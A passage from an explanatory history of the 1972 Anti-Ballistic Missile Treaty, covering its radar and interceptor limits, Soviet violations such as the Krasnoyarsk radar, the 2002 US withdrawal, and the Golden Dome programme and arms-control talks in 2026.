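The 1,300-kilometre rule and the ban on interceptors with several warheads come from statements the two sides agreed alongside the treaty, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains.

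The circle around Moscow in which launchers are permitted covers about 70,700 square kilometres, or 0.3 per cent of Soviet territory. The limit applies only to the launchers' location, so an A-350, with a range of 350 kilometres, could intercept warheads well outside the circle.

Radars needed separate limits because they are the slowest part of a defence to build and the hardest to hide. Interceptors can be stored indoors, but a 200-metre antenna takes years to build in view of satellites. The treaty limited radars around the capital to six circular complexes, each no more than 3 kilometres across. A defended missile field could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones.

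The rule on early-warning radars had to let them keep providing warning, since a country that can detect an incoming attack has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed report. An outward-facing radar on the border provides this warning, but it cannot track a warhead that has passed overhead towards a city in the interior. It is also exposed to attack.

The rule on anti-aircraft missiles addressed the Tallinn dispute, since hundreds of anti-aircraft launchers upgraded to intercept ballistic missiles would have made a limit of 100 interceptors meaningless. The ban on tests was important because an untested capability is hard to rely on, and the United States could hope to observe a test.

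Some of the longest arguments were about weapons that did not yet exist. Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable system, while Pentagon representatives did not want to give up lasers. In August 1971 Nixon decided to seek a ban on deploying such weapons but to allow research on fixed land-based ones. He also forbade detailed discussion of them, to avoid revealing American interest. A Soviet negotiator, Aleksandr Shchukin, objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". Early in 1972 the two sides settled on an agreed statement requiring them to discuss limits on any future system "based on other physical principles". They also defined a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The American diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote that phrase, which kept later inventions within the treaty's scope.

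Each side would check the other's compliance by its own means, chiefly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with these checks. A joint commission would deal with questions. The Soviet side was so secretive that it would not formally name Sary Shagan as its test range and said only that the existing ranges were well known to both sides.

Article VII of the treaty expressly permitted modernisation, which let the Soviet Union replace the A-35 with the A-135. John Irwin, an American under-secretary of state, had pointed out this drawback of a limit instead of a ban when he argued for "tearing down the Moscow system" rather than leaving each side with one that it could improve. Either side could withdraw from the treaty at six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

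### One site each

Neither country built its second site. The Pentagon argued that a defence of Washington would give the president more time to decide in a surprise attack, but Congress refused to pay for it in 1973. The Soviet Union had little interest in defending a missile field. On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that limited each side to one area. According to the FAS account of the protocol, the Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks. Each could switch to the other kind of site once, but had to give notice during a year set aside for reviewing the treaty. The first such year began in October 1977.

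Each government chose the defence it already had, but the American defence of missile silos was less likely to encourage a first strike than the Soviet defence of Moscow. Kissinger's briefing notes had listed likely criticisms, including that the Soviet Union was getting the better bargain because its defence of Moscow might be of some use against China, Britain or France, and that the American missile site was "worthless".

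Congress soon agreed with the critics. Within a year or two of the protocol, members learned that the Army itself planned to take the Grand Forks site out of operation. President Gerald Ford's administration wanted to keep the site, but Congress shut it down, the first time it had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own initiative. This left the Moscow system, which had not yet entered full service, as the only defence against intercontinental missiles that either country was still preparing to operate.

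## Did the ABM Treaty hold, and what happened when it ended?

The treaty was in force for 30 years, and neither country built a nationwide missile defence in that time. The Soviet Union broke one of the treaty's rules by building a radar in Siberia, and may have broken others. American agencies worried for much of the 1980s that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty.

### The estimate of October 1982

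In 1982 President Reagan's national security adviser asked the intelligence agencies how likely the Soviet Union was to abrogate the ABM Treaty and exceed its limits. In an estimate of Soviet missile defence that the CIA later released, they put the chance of this happening during the 1980s at 10 to 30 per cent, which they called "fairly low, but nevertheless significant".

The agencies expected restraint mainly because the treaty suited Moscow. The Soviet Union had a defence around its capital while the United States had none, and Soviet engineers had kept working while American research slowed. Leaving the treaty might also provoke the United States and its allies into a long military build-up. The agencies added that Brezhnev's government was too weak to make such a difficult decision soon, and Brezhnev died a month later.

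The agencies expected Soviet leaders to value defences mainly as protection against US retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike, and thought this would be the key military factor if Moscow left the treaty. They pointed out that the surviving missiles would arrive more slowly and in smaller numbers, so a smaller share would get past the interceptors. Destroying all the main radars might take hundreds of warheads, which the United States could spare much more easily before a Soviet attack than after one.

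Three intelligence services dissented. Army intelligence put the chance of Soviet abrogation at 10 per cent or less, because Moscow gained far more from the treaty than it could by leaving, but it expected the risk to grow in the 1990s. The State Department's analysts also considered abrogation unlikely, because they believed that Soviet leaders still feared American industry and that no defence the Soviet Union could deploy in the 1980s would significantly change the nuclear balance.

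The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the main text might have understated the danger. It argued that Soviet doctrine had always called for limiting damage in a war, and that the Soviet Union had now taken nearly every step needed before deployment. It declined to give a number because it did not think the evidence could support one.

### The breakout that never came

The agencies worried most about a system with transportable radars and above-ground launchers, because Soviet engineers might be able to build a site in months instead of years. The agencies worked out how fast four different deployments could go ahead if Soviet leaders decided on them in 1982, but stressed that these were illustrations, not forecasts.

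| Deployment | Launchers | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined: Moscow only | 500 | 1988–91 |
| Imagined: Moscow and the western Soviet Union | 1,400 | 1988–91 |
| Imagined: nationwide | 2,000 | 1988–93 |
| Imagined: larger nationwide system | 3,500 | 1991–2000 |
| Built: the A-135 at Moscow | 84 or 100 | 1992 |

The agencies roughly estimated that the nationwide system with 2,000 launchers would have taken about 13 per cent of Soviet spending on strategic forces over ten years, while the defence of Moscow within the treaty limits would take a little over 2 per cent.

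The absence of a breakout does not prove the estimate wrong, since even a 30 per cent chance means a breakout was unlikely. The Defense Intelligence Agency took the new Moscow system as proof that Soviet leaders were confident in their technology, but Soviet documents now available show that officials expected the system to stop only one or two modern missiles. The State Department's analysts were much closer to the Soviet view of what these defences could do.

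The Defense Intelligence Agency was right about Soviet ambition, however. The Soviet Union planned a later system, the A-1035, to protect important administrative and military centres beyond Moscow. Deploying it would have broken the treaty. The government asked only for a preliminary design by 1988, and nothing suggests that the system was ever built.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Yeniseysk, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one violated both conditions because it stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

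Nine months before the discovery, CIA and State Department analysts had argued that a defence extending beyond the western Soviet Union would need four or five new radars in the interior, and that nobody had yet seen one. This made the discovery of a radar there especially alarming.

The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. This was hard to believe, because the radar closely resembled the one at Pechora in the north of European Russia, which was plainly for early warning. The Reagan administration called the new radar an almost certain violation in January 1984 and a definite one a year later. Soviet officials in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty by replacing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with more powerful ones. The United States replied that both sites were older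 than the treaty.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the unfinished radar, and the next month it stopped construction. On 23 October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted to the Supreme Soviet that the radar violated the treaty. His government had already agreed to dismantle it.

The radar near Krasnoyarsk clearly breached the treaty, but it would have been a poor basis for a nationwide defence. It looked in only one direction and used waves more than a metre long, whereas the interior radars that CIA analysts had in mind would look in every direction and use fairly short waves, which suffer less from blackout. The Krasnoyarsk radar would have closed a gap in Soviet early warning against missiles from the north-east. According to Russian accounts, the government chose the site because of the cost of building in the far north.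 It seems to have broken the treaty to save money on a radar it could legally have built elsewhere, and the breach gave American opponents of the treaty their best evidence that the Soviet Union could not be trusted.

### Gomel and the air defence missiles

The other charges were weaker. In 1987 American intelligence found equipment from two missile defence radars, known in the West as Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, at an electronics plant in Gomel, now in Belarus. The treaty allowed such equipment only at test ranges and in the permitted defence area. Both radars were also part of the quickly deployable system that the agencies had described in 1982. The Reagan administration declared a violation in December 1987. Soviet officials replied that the equipment came from dismantled radars and that they were not deploying anything.

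The Soviet explanation is plausible. The Flat Twin belonged to the S-225, a short-range defence that the government had cancelled in 1984. CIA analysts thought that a single Flat Twin, without help from larger radars, would have virtually no practical ability to intercept long-range warheads, although the Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence disagreed. Moving the equipment to Gomel may have broken the wording of the treaty, but it did not threaten the United States.

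The dispute about air defence missiles was older and harder to settle. In the mid-1970s the United States noticed that a radar for the SA-5, the missile from the Tallinn sites, was operating at Sary Shagan as ballistic missiles flew in. The treaty banned testing air defence equipment against strategic missiles. Soviet officials said the radar was only monitoring the range, and the activity stopped soon after the Americans complained. Similar incidents with other equipment followed, and in 1985 the Reagan administration concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" broken the ban.

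The charge was reasonable, but proving it would have required knowing what the operators were trying to learn. Operators who track a falling warhead by radar may be recording a test or practising an interception, and the two look much alike from outside. In the CIA estimate, most agencies thought neither the SA-5 nor the newer SA-10 was suitable for missile defence as it stood, and that secret improvements could add only marginal capability. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought both might already have a limited role in missile defence.

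A third missile, the SA-X-12, caused more concern. Soviet engineers designed it to stop aircraft and short-range battlefield missiles, which the treaty permitted. Under generous assumptions about its design, the agencies concluded that its faster interceptor could also stop most types of American long-range warhead. Air Force and Navy intelligence objected that under less generous assumptions its capability would be marginal. A missile built for a permitted purpose could therefore still weaken the treaty if it also worked against long-range missiles.

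Soviet plans also included a possible treaty breach that Americans could not see. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the S-550, the short-range defence for important sites, was to be mobile or at least relocatable, with flight tests due in 1990. Soviet officials knew that deploying it would break the treaty. The flight tests might have broken it too, because the treaty also banned developing and testing mobile defences. The project appears to have ended before this became an issue.

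### The attempt to reread the treaty

By the mid-1980s the treaty was an obstacle for the United States as well. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative included research on lasers and other weapons for use in orbit, but Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons if they used new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, provided the legal argument for this interpretation.

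Sofaer started from the agreed statement that any future system "based on other physical principles" would be a subject for discussion. He reasoned that there would be nothing to discuss if Article V already banned lasers in space. He concluded that the treaty's definition of a missile defence, as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, covered only the technology of 1972.

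Defenders of the traditional reading replied that Article V did not ban the development of fixed land-based defences, so the agreed statement was still needed to prevent either side from deploying a laser at its one permitted site without further negotiation. They added that the word "currently" implied that the list of components could change, as Raymond Garthoff had intended when he wrote it.

The traditional reading was much stronger and prevailed. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, publicly rejected the new interpretation. Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and came to the same conclusion in 1987. The Reagan administration insisted its interpretation was legally correct but kept its programme within the traditional limits, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond them. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading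 in 1993.

### The Soviet reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Soviet leaders immediately condemned Reagan's plan as an attempt to prevent the Soviet Union from retaliating after an American first strike. American agencies were attributing the same purpose to Soviet defences.

The papers of Vitaly Katayev, which Podvig used to reconstruct the Soviet response, give a clearer picture of what the government did in practice. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already tried to build a powerful laser to intercept warheads, but the government ended the project in 1978 because it did not perform well enough. In 1982, American agencies were still worried by the scale of the Soviet laser effort.

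Soviet industry nevertheless saw an opportunity. In July 1985 the government approved two very large research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based defences, including the A-135 and its successors. SK-1000 covered space weapons and almost every other Soviet space project, from navigation satellites to the Mir space station. Most of the projects already existed, but bundling them as an answer to the Americans made it easier for their managers to get money. The government did not commit to deploying any of them.

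The best-known project was Skif, a laser weapon meant to attack satellites. Because no suitable laser was ready, engineers built a large mock-up to test in orbit. After Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev argued over space testing at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet officials cancelled every experiment on board that looked like a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. The rocket worked on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a diplomatic setback.

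Confidence in ground-based missile defence also declined. As part of the D-20 studies, the military specified the performance it wanted. Podvig reports that this specification was technically unrealistic, citing his interview with B. P. Vinogradov, a chief designer at one of the institutes involved. This is one man's recollection 15 years later, but it is consistent with the very low figures in the 1985 memorandum. By 1987 the military had good reason to know that Soviet engineers could not offer the country robust protection.

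The A-135 lost much of its purpose in December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating the Pershing II, the missile the system was best able to stop.

Soviet leaders came to rely on offensive measures to counter an American missile defence. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat such a defence, and in the summer of 1987 the government approved two programmes. One was meant to improve Soviet missiles with shorter-burning engines, better decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. The other was meant to attack the satellites the defence would depend on.

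As one way to complicate a defence in space, engineers studied a version of the heavy SS-18 missile with eight separate second stages. A defence that attacked missiles during the boost phase would soon have eight targets instead of one. The Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, so the whole force would have become 2,464 targets. The designers calculated that the change would reduce the missile's payload only slightly.

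Soviet officials estimated that the anti-satellite programme would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison makes the programme look too cheap, because SK-1000 included space stations and launchers unrelated to missile defence. But most of the countermeasures used familiar technology, and the Soviet Union could have built them without matching the American programme.

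Podvig concludes that this gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop making limits on American defences a condition for cutting offensive weapons. At Reykjavik they had withdrawn large concessions because Reagan would not accept such limits. A year later they effectively dropped the demand. He rejects the popular claim that the Strategic Defense Initiative bankrupted the Soviet Union, because most of the Soviet projects predated it and many existed only on paper. This argument is fairly convincing, though he warns that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable. He also finds that the American programme made arms control harder and strengthened those in Moscow who wanted more weapons.

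The Soviet Union deployed none of its missile improvements as planned, because the United States never built the defence they were meant to defeat. But some of the research survived, including work on a glide vehicle that Russia later presented as a response to a different American system.

### The withdrawal of 2002

In the 1990s American concern shifted from the Soviet arsenal to countries such as North Korea and Iran, which might build a few long-range missiles. The treaty banned a defence of the whole United States, however small, and Russia would not agree to change that. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice to withdraw, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

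President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents had already agreed to reduce their arsenals, and in May 2002 they signed a treaty to cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. Russia immediately responded to the end of the ABM Treaty by declaring itself free of START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

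In 1982 the American agencies expected that if the United States withdrew from the treaty, Moscow would deploy more missiles, make them better at getting through defences, and "almost certainly" build a defence with about 2,000 launchers. When the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia was poorer than the Soviet Union had been. It made its missiles better at getting through defences, but its arsenal kept shrinking and it did not build the larger defence. It modernised the main radar around Moscow but retired the long-range interceptors.

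### Did the withdrawal cause Russia's new weapons?

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented five new nuclear weapons and blamed the end of the treaty for them. They were a heavy missile (Sarmat), a glide vehicle (Avangard), a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Burevestnik), a nuclear-powered torpedo (Poseidon) and a missile launched from aircraft (Kinzhal). He said that without a response, Russia's nuclear potential would lose its value and "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted". According to a paper published by NIPP (2021), this is clearly impossible in the foreseeable future, even if the United States deployed a massive defence.

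The critics are right about the defence that existed. The United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Russia had roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. If every interceptor had stopped one warhead, about 3 per cent of a full attack would have been blocked. Even if an American first strike had destroyed nine tenths of the warheads, about 150 would have been left, and more than 100 would have got through.

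But Russian planners, like McNamara in the 1960s, had to consider the defence their enemy might have in 20 years. After the United States withdrew in 2002, the treaty no longer limited that future defence, so the withdrawal could affect Russian plans even though the American defence stayed small.

The history of the glide vehicle suggests mixed motives. Soviet leaders approved it in February 1987, as part of a new missile called Albatros, in reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Podvig notes that the bureau behind it was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile under development, and the project was its way to get one. The vehicle flew twice in 1990, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented the test as a response to American defences. Work on the vehicle therefore began before the American withdrawal from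 the treaty, but the withdrawal probably helped its designers get money for it.

Russia would probably have developed some form of Sarmat anyway, because it needed to replace its old SS-18s. Kinzhal's range is too short for it to be much of a response to a defence of the United States. The torpedo and the nuclear-powered cruise missile are easier to explain as answers to missile defence, since both would avoid interceptors designed to hit warheads in space. They are strange and expensive weapons for a country that could already overwhelm the existing defence with ordinary missiles.

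The most direct effect of the withdrawal was probably the end of START II. It had never come into force, and many Russian officers disliked it, so it might have failed anyway. But Russia kept its land-based MIRVs and built new ones. These weaken first-strike stability because a single warhead can destroy a missile carrying several, which gives both sides a reason to fire first.

### Golden Dome and the end of New START

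In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence of the United States against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. The director of the programme, now called Golden Dome, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage will combine existing systems by 2028 to protect against attacks by smaller powers and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, will add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

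The first stage resembles the limited defence of the leadership that the ABM Treaty once allowed. The second could include interceptors that orbit the Earth, which the treaty banned and the Pentagon is now paying companies to develop. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. A full system might need thousands of these interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

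Guetlein's official estimate is $185 billion over ten years, or about $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year, for a system that would carry out all of Trump's order. The estimates may cover different systems, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the project on both grounds.

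Funding for Golden Dome is already a problem. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for the 2027 budget year, nearly all of it through a special budget bill. Senators instead proposed about $9.8 billion in ordinary funding and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Programme officials say they are still on course for 2028. Russian and Chinese planners therefore don't know whether they will face a small defence in 2035, a very large one or an unfinished one, and the cautious course is to prepare for the large one.

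No treaty now limits the strategic weapons or missile defences of Russia or the United States. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The treaty did little to limit defences beyond banning the conversion of launchers for offensive missiles to hold interceptors, but its limits and inspections had given each side a fairly clear idea of how many warheads a defence might face.

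Talks between the United States and Russia on strategic stability have barely begun. On 20 October 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said he saw no basis for resuming the dialogue. The Russian news site Vesti quoted him as saying that officials met only occasionally, on the margins of international meetings. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reports that a month later, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the Trump administration surprised many observers by pressing for talks on nuclear reductions. After meeting Putin and Xi, Trump said that an agreement would be hard to reach but that he would keep working on it.

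China, Russia and the United States now intend to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It is unclear whether they will discuss missile defence. Talks on risk reduction often deal with hotlines and warnings of missile tests, which are easier to agree on than limits on weapons. Kosygin objected in 1967 to an agreement that covered only defences, and one that covered only offensive weapons would now face the opposite objection, because Russia and China would have to accept fewer missiles without knowing how many interceptors the United States will have.
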